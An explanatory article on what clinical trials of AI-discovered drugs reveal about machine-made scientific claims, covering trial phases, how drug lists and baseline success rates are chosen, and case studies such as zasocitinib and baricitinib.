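# What clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs show about trusting scientific claims made by machines

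## What the trial phases test and where AI enters drug discovery

A drug is AI-discovered if researchers relied largely on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to find its biological target, its molecule or a new use for it. The term has no official definition. Companies have tested such drugs in people since 2020, and as of November 2026 none had full approval in the United States.

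People can check many AI outputs within minutes, for example by running a program or putting a proof through a proof checker. Checking a claim that some protein drives some disease takes years and a lot of money, because the evidence has to come from patients. AI-discovered drugs are among the few machine-made scientific claims that have gone through this kind of test, so their trials are of interest outside medicine too. To judge how far the results justify believing a machine's untested scientific claims, a reader needs to know what each stage of drug development can reveal and which part of the work the machine did.

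### From target to approval

Almost all drugs work by changing what a protein in the body does. Researchers call that protein the drug's target. A useful target has to play a causal part in the disease and be what *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* calls "druggable", meaning that a compound or an antibody can act on it.

Suppose a team wants to treat a disease that scars the lungs, and notices that scarred tissue contains a lot of one protein. The protein might be driving the scarring. It might also be a by-product, or part of the body's attempt at repair, in which case blocking it would do nothing or make patients worse. The *target claim* is the team's bet that acting on this protein will change the course of the disease.

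Next the team needs a compound. Many molecules will bind to a given protein, but a drug must also be selective, reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts and have tolerable side effects, as the drug-industry columnist David Shaywitz points out in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Public databases list more than a million compounds with known biological activity, while marketed drugs number only in the thousands. The *molecule claim* is that one particular compound will reach and affect its target safely in people.

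Tests in cells and animals come next. Before giving the compound to anyone in the United States, the team must send its animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national drug regulator, which has 30 days to review them. Trials in people then run in three phases. The sizes, lengths and rates below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, and the questions roughly follow *Summary of the clinical trial phases*, from the University of North Carolina (UNC).

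| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | How does the body handle the drug, and what dose is safe? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Does it *seem* to work in patients? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | Does it work, and is it really safe? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

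Companies often split Phase II in two. *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, describes Phase IIa as a trial in which a small group takes rising doses while researchers look for "proof of concept", a measurable biological effect related to the target. Phase IIb tests more people to find the best dose. Phase III is a large randomized trial that usually compares the drug with a placebo or the current standard treatment. Regulators have traditionally expected two successful Phase III trials before approving a drug.

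Multiplying the FDA's three shares gives roughly 6 to 7 approvals for every 100 drugs that enter Phase I. Other counts are higher, and which one to use as a yardstick turns out to matter a good deal. None of them is high, though. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled published figures going back to 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials failed. (Several members of that team work for groups that oppose animal testing, which the paper partly blames, but the failure rate itself is in line with other sources.)

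### Which claim each phase tests

Phase I mostly tests the molecule claim. Researchers can learn how much of the compound gets into the blood, how long it stays there and what side effects it causes. The healthy volunteers in the lung example have no scarring, so their results can't show whether blocking the protein slows it. Cancer drugs are a partial exception because their Phase I trials enroll patients with the cancer in question, but the groups are small and the trials still mainly test dose and safety. A drug aimed at the wrong target can therefore pass Phase I.

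Phase II is the first serious test of the target claim because it is the first time a sizable group of people with the disease takes the drug. It tests *efficacy*, whether the drug improves the disease. This is also the phase where the largest share of drugs drop out, before the expensive final trials. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, gathers several counts of why drugs fail. In one, lack of efficacy explained 51% of Phase II failures and 66% of Phase III failures. Another followed 640 new drugs that had reached pivotal, late-stage trials. Of these, 54% failed, and 57% of the failures were due to inadequate efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial or funding reasons.

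AstraZeneca's experience suggests more directly that target choice contributes to failure. The company tightened its checks on target choice, drug exposure and patient selection, and the share of its candidates that advanced from nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. According to the company, most of the remaining failures came from a wrong biological hypothesis. Deep Phenotype rightly treats this explanation as the company's interpretation, since nobody published a breakdown of those failures.

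Phase II is the first serious test of a drug, but these studies are too small to show whether the drug is beneficial, according to the FDA's guide. That is why Phase III trials are needed.

### Why a Phase II failure is hard to read

A drug can fail in Phase II even when its target is right. Too little of the drug may reach the diseased tissue, and Phase I can miss this because blood is easier to sample than the brain or lungs. *Structure–Tissue Exposure/Selectivity Relationship (STR) on Carbamates of Cannabidiol* describes two similar compounds, designed to act on the same molecule, that reached similar levels in the blood but different levels in the brain. The dose may also be too low to occupy the target fully, which produces a false negative. Or the trial may enroll too few patients or the wrong ones. Deep Phenotype reports that only 31% of 114 British trials that recruited between 1994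 and 2002 met their original recruitment goal.

So a Phase II success needs several things to be true at once. Write $T$ for "the target claim is right", $M$ for "the compound reaches and affects the target well enough in patients", and $D$ for "the trial is able to detect the benefit". If we ignore lucky flukes, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(T) \times P(M \mid T) \times P(D \mid T, M)$$

If a hypothetical drug has a 50% chance of having the right target, and the compound and the trial each have an 80% chance of being sound, its chance of success is 32%, close to the FDA's figure for Phase II. Out of 100 such drugs, 68 would fail, and 50 of those would have the wrong target. A failure would therefore raise the probability of a wrong target from 50% to about 74%, which is evidence against the target but well short of a refutation. A success would count in favor of both the target and the molecule.

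Nobody knows what share of efficacy failures each cause accounts for. One research group that blames poor tissue exposure for many of them offered case studies but no overall fraction. Filipova and colleagues' findings set off a similar dispute in 2026, when a critic, Dr. Groenen, attributed efficacy failures largely to human decisions about dose, endpoints and patients. The reply, *Six decades of evidence*, accepts that such decisions may contribute but says the cited studies don't show that they are the main cause. The dispute was about animal testing, but the same missing data make it hard to say why an AI-discovered drug failed.

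A successful result is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on what the trial measured. Before a trial starts, its designers pick an *endpoint*, the measurement that will decide the result. In a slow disease, the outcome patients care about may take years to appear, so designers often use a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as a blood marker in place of survival. This works only if changes in the marker reliably predict changes in the outcome. Shaywitz, who once worked in experimental medicine at Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of validation before it would stop a program because of a biomarker, and he says persuading a regulator to accept one as an endpoint is far harder. A small Phase IIa trial may show that a drug hits its target and shifts a marker without settling the target claim, which is about the course of the disease.

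### Where AI enters

Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks: getting from a disease to a mechanism, from a mechanism to a drug, and from a drug to the right patient. AI can help with any of them, and the claim the machine made depends on which task it was used for.

To find a target, software searches genetic data, measurements of diseased tissue and published papers for proteins that seem to drive a disease. Phase II is the first real test of the resulting target claim. AI identified the target and designed the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring, so the drug's trials test both the target and the molecule.

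When AI is used to design a molecule, people have usually chosen the target already, and a model proposes compounds or predicts how they will behave. The output is a molecule claim. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to make GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, bind its target very tightly and last longer in the body. If the antibody helps patients, the AI deserves credit for those properties, but credit for the target claim belongs to whoever first connected the target with asthma.

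*Finding a new use for an old drug.* A model matches an existing compound with a disease that nobody has used it for. This is in effect a target claim about the new disease, even if no one can name the protein responsible. Earlier trials have already tested much of the molecule claim, so a repurposed drug can sometimes move faster into Phase II, as BrightFocus' *Phases of Clinical Trials* explains. The drug's safety record provides almost no evidence about the AI.

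A model can also predict who will respond to a drug, or search medical records for people who qualify for a trial. These predictions are about groups of patients, and good ones make a drug's real benefit easier to detect. AI can also help tailor treatment to individual patients. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI picks the tumor targets for each participant in a Phase III cancer trial by Moderna and Merck.

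AI's most visible progress so far has been with molecules. Shaywitz attributes this to convenience, since labeled data on molecules are plentiful and the problems are easier to model. *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, published by Koller's company insitro, summarizes her complaint that the field risks building "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning better molecules for the wrong targets. Koller has a stake in this argument because insitro works on finding targets, but the failure counts above support it and do not come from her company.

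### Cures as an argument about AI policy

AI companies often cite future medicines as a reason to keep developing AI. OpenAI, which sells the technology, makes the full case in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, and a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to approval. Faster progress would save and prolong many lives, and OpenAI argues that AI is beginning to bring it about.

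In September 2026 this became an argument about whether to slow AI down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow. AI advocates objected that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski answered that rhetoric "is no substitute for results", pointing out that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade and very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II.

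AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with an FDA decision due in early 2027, though its discoverer resists the AI label. Rentosertib and GB-0895 are in Phase III. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a drug from the AI company Recursion for a neurovascular condition proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working. Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial.

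A short list of results is weaker evidence against future cures than it may look, because drug development is slow. Deep Phenotype uses a standard industry model in which a drug takes 108 months to get from nomination as a candidate to launch. A compound nominated in 2020 would reach the market in 2029 if everything went well. The late-stage trials now running therefore test drugs found with the AI tools of several years ago, and they provide little evidence about what the models of 2026 would propose.

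The delay argument also has a problem, because faster computers do not make a disease progress faster. Of those 108 months, Deep Phenotype assigns 54 to treating patients and waiting for the outcome, 16 to regulatory review, 12 to the final preclinical work and 26 to running the trials (opening sites, enrolling people, cleaning data). It assumes that AI could cut the time spent running trials by 40–60% and the preclinical work by 10–25%, and nothing else, which would save 11.6 to 18.6 months, or 11–17% of the total. These are the newsletter's own assumptions, and better ways of choosing patients or of reading a drug's effect early could also shorten the wait. OpenAI cites an estimate of more than 20% for the clinical phases alone.

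Either way, saving a year or two is a small gain compared with having fewer drugs fail. Shaywitz and his co-authors modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development, and found that a higher probability of success in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, made the most difference. The promise of cures therefore depends heavily on whether AI can pick better targets, because a compound with the wrong target will fail in Phase II even if it gets there faster.

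## Deciding which drugs to count and what to compare them with

If AI-discovered drugs pass their trials more often than other drugs do, one reason may be that AI helps researchers choose better targets or molecules. To find out whether they do, someone has to list the AI-discovered drugs and choose a *baseline*, the historical success rate to compare them with. Published lists range from 75 drugs to more than 173, and baselines for Phase II range from about 27% to 58%. The same trial results can therefore look good or bad depending on the list and baseline used.

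### Three ways to draw up the list

The easiest way to decide which drugs to count is to go company by company. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) did this in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study that was the first to analyze the field's trial results. They went through the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies (firms built around AI) and found 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney medicine, their broad definition of AI-discovered drugs included small molecules, biological drugs, vaccines, old drugs with AI-found uses, and compounds aimed at AI-found targets.

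Other researchers can repeat a count by company, and a drug stays on the list whether it succeeds or fails. But an AI company may own drugs that owe little to AI, and a large pharmaceutical company may use AI heavily without being "AI-native". *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), a report from the British medical research foundation Wellcome, has separate appendices for "AI-first" companies and AI-derived drugs in trials.

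A second method is to ask whether the AI in each program proposed the target, designed the molecule or suggested a new use. This fits the purpose best because it links a trial result to a particular claim the machine made. It is also the hardest method to apply, since companies seldom publish enough detail. Generate Biomedicines, for example, calls its asthma antibody GB-0895 "optimized using AI", which could mean anything from a redesign to some late adjustments. Niazi (2026), in *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, warns that companies apply the "AI-discovered" label unevenly and that many of the reported outcomes come from the companies themselves.

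The third method relies on the sponsor's own statements. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, includes a drug if its sponsor credits an AI platform with a large part in finding the target or molecule, whether in a press release, regulatory filing or peer-reviewed paper. Anyone can look up such a statement, but a company that is raising money has a reason to make it. Official records can't settle a dispute over the claim, because neither FDA approval records nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, classifies drugs by the use of AI.

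All three methods also need a rule for what counts as AI. Chemists have designed drugs with computers for more than 40 years. *Computer-aided drug discovery* (Clarke, Palazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve landmark drugs that such methods helped produce, including the cancer drugs imatinib (2001) and sotorasib (2021). The oldest is captopril, a blood-pressure pill approved in 1981, whose developers used a technique that fits a statistical relationship between a compound's structure and its activity. That technique is close to "software that learns patterns from data". The difference between captopril and a drug designed by a modern generative model is one of degree, and people draw the line in different places.

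### Why the published totals differ

The figure of 117 drugs comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). It covers drugs from 63 companies as of December 1, 2025. "AI-enabled" is broader than "AI-discovered" because, as IntuitionLabs explains, it includes any use of machine learning in finding the target, designing the molecule or improving the trial. A drug that people discovered without AI could therefore qualify if machine learning helped to plan its trial.

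The largest figure, "over 173" programs in early 2026, comes from the trade outlet Medspark. IntuitionLabs reports it alongside an estimate of about 175 from another publication, and cautions that each publisher uses its own classification.

More drugs entered trials between 2023 and 2026, but that growth explains only some of the difference. Medspark puts the number of programs in trials in late 2023 at roughly two dozen, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 67 of the 75 molecules in the BCG group were still in trials that year. The second count is almost three times the first, so Medspark's sevenfold rise since then may partly reflect a change in what it counts.

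The number of finished trials is also odd. Haque and colleagues found that 60 of their 117 drugs had completed Phase I and only 8 had completed Phase II. Two years earlier, Jayatunga and colleagues had Phase II results for 10 molecules from a smaller group. The longer list is therefore not the shorter one plus newer drugs, and nobody has reconciled the two in print.

The figure of 8 out of 117 is also not a success rate, because most of the other drugs had not yet had time to finish Phase II, and a completed trial may have had a bad result. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), a study by MIT researchers, found that about 81% of Phase II trials ran to completion, but a far smaller share of the drugs in them went on to Phase III.

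### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill under priority review at the FDA, shows how much these definitions matter. In plaque psoriasis, an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches of skin. The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that carries inflammatory signals inside cells. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

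The case for calling zasocitinib an AI drug rests on how the biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates from physical laws how tightly a compound should bind to a protein. This helped with the hard problem of blocking the enzyme TYK2 without also blocking its close relatives, the JAK enzymes. Drugs that block those carry warnings about serious side effects. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, one of zasocitinib's developers describes laboratory tests of how strongly it and several rival drugs block TYK2 and each of three JAK enzymes.

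However, no AI system had to propose the target. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, reports that Nimbus had worked on a TYK2 drug for a decade. Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own TYK2 pill, Sotyktu, in 2022, so people already knew that blocking TYK2 could treat psoriasis when the drug company Takeda bought zasocitinib that December for $4 billion upfront. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for zasocitinib, which the company identified in 2020.

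Zasocitinib's trials provide almost no evidence about whether AI can find targets, but they do bear on the molecule claim. *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu, 2026) reported in June 2026 that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu head to head. This result is more useful for judging the molecule than the comparison with placebo, because both pills block the same enzyme and the difference has to come from the molecules and their doses. It is decent evidence that Nimbus made a better molecule, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from machine learning, physics-based modeling or the company's chemists.

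This drug is hard to classify under each way of counting. Counting by company requires deciding whether Nimbus was AI-native, and the drug now belongs to Takeda, which is not. Counting by the AI's role could include the drug for its molecule but not for its target. Relying on the sponsor's word requires choosing between the company that discovered the drug and the one that ran the late trials.

### Baricitinib for COVID-19

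Baricitinib is easy to leave off a list of AI-discovered drugs, even though the AI's contribution is clear, because Eli Lilly already sold it for rheumatoid arthritis when the pandemic began. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed in *The Lancet* that it might treat COVID-19. They had searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The graph is a large database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, partly extracted from scientific papers by machine learning. Of the 378 compounds in it that block AAK1, 47 were approved medicines and six bound the protein strongly. Baricitinib stood out because ordinary doses should produce a high enough concentration in the blood to block AAK1.

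Large randomized trials followed quickly:

- In ACTT-2, a US government trial, 1,033 hospitalized patients took the antiviral remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo. The median time to recovery was 7 days with baricitinib and 8 without.
- COV-BARRIER, Lilly's own trial of 1,525 patients, missed its main endpoint, which was progression to more intensive breathing support or death. But 8% of the baricitinib group died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo.
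- RECOVERY, a British trial of 8,156 patients, found that 12% died with baricitinib and 14% with usual care alone.

The FDA gave baricitinib full approval for certain hospitalized adults with COVID-19 in May 2022. If using AI to find a new use for an existing drug counts as AI discovery, baricitinib is an exception to the common statement that no AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval. Trackers that report zero approvals are in effect counting only new molecules.

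The trials confirmed that baricitinib helps COVID-19 patients, but they did not confirm BenevolentAI's reason for choosing it. The drug also calms the immune overreaction that kills many of these patients, because it blocks JAK enzymes, and this may account for most or all of the benefit. Doctors had reason to try immune-calming drugs without the AI, so we can't be certain how much it added, though BenevolentAI did name baricitinib before the trials began.

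Jayatunga and colleagues left COVID-19 molecules out of their study. There is a good argument for this, because pandemic trials recruited patients unusually quickly and regulators worked under emergency rules, so ordinary success rates are a poor comparison. But this also left out what is probably the best-confirmed use that AI has proposed for a drug. Counting only AI companies' own drugs would have missed it anyway, since the drug belongs to Lilly.

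| Drug | Count by company | Count by AI's role | Count by sponsor's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (lung scarring) | Yes | Yes, for target and molecule | Yes |
| GB-0895 (asthma) | Yes | Yes, for the molecule | Yes |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Depends on how one classes Nimbus | Partly, for the molecule | Its discoverer objects to the label |
| Baricitinib (COVID-19) | No, Lilly owns it | Yes, for the new use | BenevolentAI takes credit, but Lilly is the sponsor |

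### Labels that people add after the result

Borderline drugs like these cause a worse problem if people decide whether to call them AI-discovered after seeing the trial results. Reporters and investors take more interest in a drug that works. BioPharma Dive wrote that interest in zasocitinib at the time of its 2022 sale centered on its mechanism. After Phase III succeeded, the brokerage site iTiger carried a news story headlined *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies*. If Phase III had failed, the drug might have been recorded as another disappointing psoriasis pill, with no mention of AI.

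Suppose 100 drugs all made some modest use of machine learning, and 30 of them succeed. If people later attach the AI label to all 30 successes but to only half of the 70 failures, the "AI-discovered" group has 30 successes out of 65, a rate of 46%. The AI added nothing in this example. In general, if the true success rate is $p$, and successes and failures get the label with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then

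$$\text{apparent rate} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The apparent rate equals $p$ only when $a = b$.

The bias can also make AI look worse than it is, if a survey applies a looser rule to failures than to successes. If all 70 failures keep the label but only half of the successes do, the success rate falls to 15 out of 85, or 18%. The IntuitionLabs survey shows how this could happen. It includes two drugs from Schrödinger, a company whose platform is also based on physics, and Schrödinger stopped one of them after two treatment-related deaths. Yet the survey's table of leading candidates omits zasocitinib. The survey also lists a failed lung cancer drug, bemcentinib, among the field's setbacks because the drug was "associated with computationally driven target discovery".

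When a group has few drugs, the decision to count a single one matters. If 4 of 10 drugs succeeded, adding an eleventh that also succeeded raises the success rate from 40% to 45%.

The solution is to decide whether each drug counts as AI-discovered from documents that predate its trial result. Baricitinib qualifies because BenevolentAI published its proposal to use the drug for COVID-19 before the trial results came out. But counting baricitinib without the other drugs that people proposed with AI for COVID-19, including the ones that failed, would still be picking a winner afterwards. Clarke and colleagues describe a large pandemic effort to screen compounds by computer and find new uses for old drugs, and say that it produced no novel approved drug.

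### What drugs achieved before AI

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of drugs, because the same success rate can look average against one baseline and improved against another. The BCG study put the Phase II success rate of AI-discovered molecules at about 40%. The review of cancer drug discovery cited earlier describes this as consistent with historical averages of around 40%. PitchBook, which sells data to investors, compared it with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI was already improving success rates, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook also suggested that a drug's overall chance of approval might rise from about 8% to 18%.

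Both baselines come from credible sources. Most published figures are based on a few large commercial databases of drug programs, which analysts use to calculate the share of programs in one phase that moved on to the next. Hay and colleagues (2014) studied 4,451 drugs from 835 companies between 2003 and 2011. BIO, the US biotechnology trade group, covered 2006–2015 and then, with the data company Informa and the analytics firm QLS Advisors, 2011–2020. The later report drew on 12,728 phase transitions in 9,704 programs, according to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. DiMasi and colleagues (2010) studied 1,316 drugs from 50 companies. Wong and colleagues had the largest sample, with more than 21,000 compounds in trials from 2000 to 2015.

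| Source | Years | What it counts | Phase II to III | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 1993–2009 | Each drug's lead use | 45% | 19% |
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | Each drug's lead use | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | Every use of every drug | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| BIO | 2006–2015 | Every use of every drug | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| BIO, Informa and QLS | 2011–2020 | Every use of every drug | About 29% | About 8% |
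| Wong and colleagues, observed transitions | 2005–2015 | Every use of every drug | 27.4% | 5.7% |
| Wong and colleagues, reconstructed paths | 2000–2015 | Every use of every drug | 58.3% as published, probably 48.6% | 13.8% |

The newest publications add little newer data. PitchBook's 29% matches the BIO figure for 2011–2020. The 2026 review by Filipova and colleagues pooled 25 publications whose data end in 2017. Most AI-discovered drugs entered trials later than that, so every comparison assumes that the industry's ordinary success rate has stayed about the same.

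### Drugs and uses

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences in what analysts count. Companies often test one drug against several diseases. If a cancer drug fails in four types of tumor and wins approval for a fifth, it is one success out of one when analysts count drugs, but one out of five when they count pairs of drugs and diseases. Hay and colleagues did both with the same data. Counting every use gave a Phase II success rate of 32.4%, while counting only each drug's lead use (normally the one furthest along) gave 39.5%.

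This explains much of the difference between the two verdicts. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules, and the historical success rate per molecule is around 40%. PitchBook compared their result with 29%, the rate per pairing of a drug with a disease. This mismatch accounts for at least part of the improvement PitchBook reported.

### How the same database gives 27% and 49%

The highest figure in the table has a different cause, the treatment of missing trials. Analysts usually take the programs with a finished Phase II trial on record and calculate what share advanced. Wong and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each drug's whole path. If a drug appeared in Phase III with no Phase II trial on record, they assumed that the trial had taken place and succeeded, and added it to the data.

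Let $N$ be the number of programs with a finished Phase II trial on record, $A$ the number of these that moved on, and $M$ the number that appeared in Phase III without any Phase II record. In slightly simplified form, the two rates are

$$\text{observed transitions} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{reconstructed paths} = \frac{A + M}{N + M}$$

Suppose 100 programs have a Phase II record and 27 of them advance to Phase III, where another 40 programs appear without a Phase II record. The first method gives a success rate of 27%. The second also counts the 40 as Phase II successes, which gives 67 out of 140, or 48%. The difference in years between the two rows for Wong and colleagues matters much less. When they restricted the reconstruction to 2006–2015, the overall success rate changed by 0.6 percentage points.

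Their published Phase II figure of 58.3% is probably a mistake, though. Wong and colleagues also give separate rates for nine disease groups, which together contain all 21,180 Phase II paths, and the weighted average of those rates is 48.6%. The same calculation reproduces their overall figures for Phase I and Phase III. The row for infectious diseases also shows 58.3%, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong place. That would explain why lead uses appear to do worse than all uses in Phase II (55.9% against 58.3%) but better in the other two phases. If the overall Phase II rate is 48.6%, lead uses do better in all three. A normal Phase II success rate of 58% is therefore probably about ten points too high.

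Even the corrected figure may be too high a baseline. Filling in missing trials makes sense if the drug skipped Phase II because of strong early results, or if the trial took place somewhere with poor records. Baricitinib, for example, went almost straight into large COVID-19 trials, and this method would credit it with a Phase II success. But the method can only add successes, because a drug that fails an unrecorded Phase II trial never reaches Phase III, and so leaves no sign that a trial is missing.

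Suppose 1,000 drugs have a true success rate of 30% and a third of their Phase II records are missing at random. About 667 records remain, 200 of them successes, so the usual method correctly gives 30%. Reconstruction adds the 100 missing successes but none of the 233 missing failures, which gives 39%. Wong and colleagues justify their approach by saying recent trial records are fairly complete. They also point out that the two methods would agree if no transitions were missing, but the methods' estimates are about 20 points apart.

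If researchers build their list of AI-discovered drugs from the trials that companies report, without filling in any gaps, they should compare it with a baseline made in the same way. That rules out both 48.6% and 58.3% as baselines.

### Disease, type of drug and choice of patients

Success rates also vary by disease. Among the transitions that Wong and colleagues observed from 2005 to 2015, 20% of cancer programs passed Phase II, compared with 26% in autoimmune and inflammatory disease, 30% in disorders of the brain and nerves, 35% in infectious disease and 38% in heart disease. In Phase III, about 36% of cancer drugs succeed, compared with 59% of all drugs.

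The large share of cancer trials in the BCG study makes a general baseline only slightly unfair to AI in Phase II. About half of the study's trials were in cancer, compared with 37% of the programs in the general baseline. Raising the baseline's cancer share to half lowers its expected Phase II success rate from 27.4% to about 26%, a much smaller change than the one from counting drugs instead of uses.

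How a trial picks its patients matters more. Some cancer trials enroll only people whose tumors carry a certain marker, such as a mutation that the drug is meant to exploit. Wong and colleagues found that 39% of the cancer programs that selected patients in this way passed Phase II, compared with 17% of those that did not. An AI company that works mainly on cancers with known mutations could beat the general cancer average by a wide margin without any help from its AI. (When Wong and colleagues also included trials that were testing new markers, the overall advantage disappeared, so it seems to come from using an established marker.)

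The type of drug also matters. The 2011–2020 report concluded that more complex biological drugs generally had a higher chance of approval. It put the chance of a vaccine getting from Phase I to approval at 9.7%. Wong and colleagues report 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases, but that is their reconstructed figure. Their count of observed transitions gives 11.4%, so most of the gap comes from the method.

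Category names can also mislead. BIO gives drugs for rare diseases a 25.3% chance of getting from Phase I to approval, while Wong and colleagues give them 6.2%. BIO left out rare cancers, which Wong and colleagues included. Without those cancers, Wong and colleagues' figure rises to 13.6%, still about half of BIO's. The form of lung scarring that rentosertib treats is a rare disease, so the drug's prospects at the start of Phase I were either much better or much worse than average, depending on the source.

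Success rates also change over time. By Wong and colleagues' count of transitions, the overall rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then began to recover. They warn that their figure for 2015 is too high, because their software treats a program as a failure only after a long period without activity (540 days for Phase II). Many abandoned programs were therefore not yet counted, while those that had advanced already counted as successes. A success rate for AI-discovered drugs can be too high for the same reason, since most of these drugs are recent.

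### Choosing a baseline

A fair baseline should match the list of AI-discovered drugs in these ways:

- **Unit.** A list of molecules needs a rate per molecule. If a drug is in trials for three diseases, both sides should count it the same way.
- **Meaning of success.** Most baselines count a drug as successful if it moves to the next phase. A drug that meets its goals in Phase II but loses its funding is a failure by that measure, and a list based on press releases might record it as a success.
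- **Missing and unfinished trials.** Researchers should either fill in missing trials on both sides or on neither, and wait equally long before treating silence as failure.
- **Disease and patients.** Cancer needs its own baseline, and so do cancer trials that select patients by a marker.
- **Type of drug.** Antibodies, vaccines and pills have different records, and an old drug with a new use has already passed some safety tests. A well-proven target, as in zasocitinib's case, makes success likelier too.
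- **Period and company.** DiMasi and colleagues' 45% comes from 50 companies in the years up to 2009, which makes it a doubtful guide to young biotech firms in the 2020s.

No published baseline meets all of these conditions for AI-discovered drugs. For the BCG study's Phase II result, the closest available figure is probably the 39.5% that Hay and colleagues found for each drug's lead use. It uses the same unit of counting, but its data are more than a decade old and cover a different mix of diseases. Against that baseline, the AI-discovered molecules did about as well in Phase II as ordinary ones.

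## What 21 of 24 and 4 of 10 can show

Most statements about how AI-discovered drugs do in trials go back to two figures in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a BCG study of AI-native companies by Jayatunga and colleagues. By December 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. Reviewers and investors still rely on these figures. The Phase I result is hard to attribute to luck. The Phase II sample is so small that its result is compatible with AI having either halved or doubled the industry's usual success rate of 29%.

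### How the study counted

Jayatunga and colleagues sorted their 75 molecules by five kinds of AI contribution, such as finding a target or a new use for an old drug. According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, they wanted to see whether the kind of contribution affected success in trials. Old drugs with new uses dominated the pipeline before 2020 but made up only about 15% of it by 2023. The number of molecules had been growing by more than 60% a year, so most were too new to have a result. Ten Phase II results spread over five kinds of contribution average two each, which is far too few for a comparison.

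The study's failures include drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. Such decisions often caused the Phase I failures, and several Phase II programs stopped because of changed priorities or operational trouble. Most baselines count such drugs as failures, so a fair comparison has to do the same, even though these reasons don't seem to reflect on the drug itself. Companies also have some freedom to describe a disappointing result as a change of priorities. If three of the six unsuccessful Phase II programs had ended for business or operational reasons, leaving them out would raise the success rate from 4 out of 10 to 4 out of 7, or 57%.

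Even a finished trial can be hard to classify. DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered Phase I in 2020 and is often called the first AI-designed drug tested in people. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, describes its safety profile as favorable, but IntuitionLabs reports that its sponsor abandoned it because it "failed to meet the study's criteria". Whether DSP-1181 counts as a success depends on whether success means that people tolerated the drug or that it advanced to the next phase. Reclassifying one drug changes the success rate by about four percentage points in Phase I, where the sample is 24 drugs, and by ten points in Phase II, where it is 10.

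Jayatunga and colleagues concluded from the Phase I result that AI is "highly capable" of designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. They called the Phase II rate comparable to historical averages and noted the limited sample. This interpretation fits what each phase tests, since Phase I is mostly about the molecule and Phase II is the first serious test of the target. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, also find it the most natural interpretation, but they add that the evidence does not establish it causally and that both the pattern and its interpretation could shift as results for more drugs come in.

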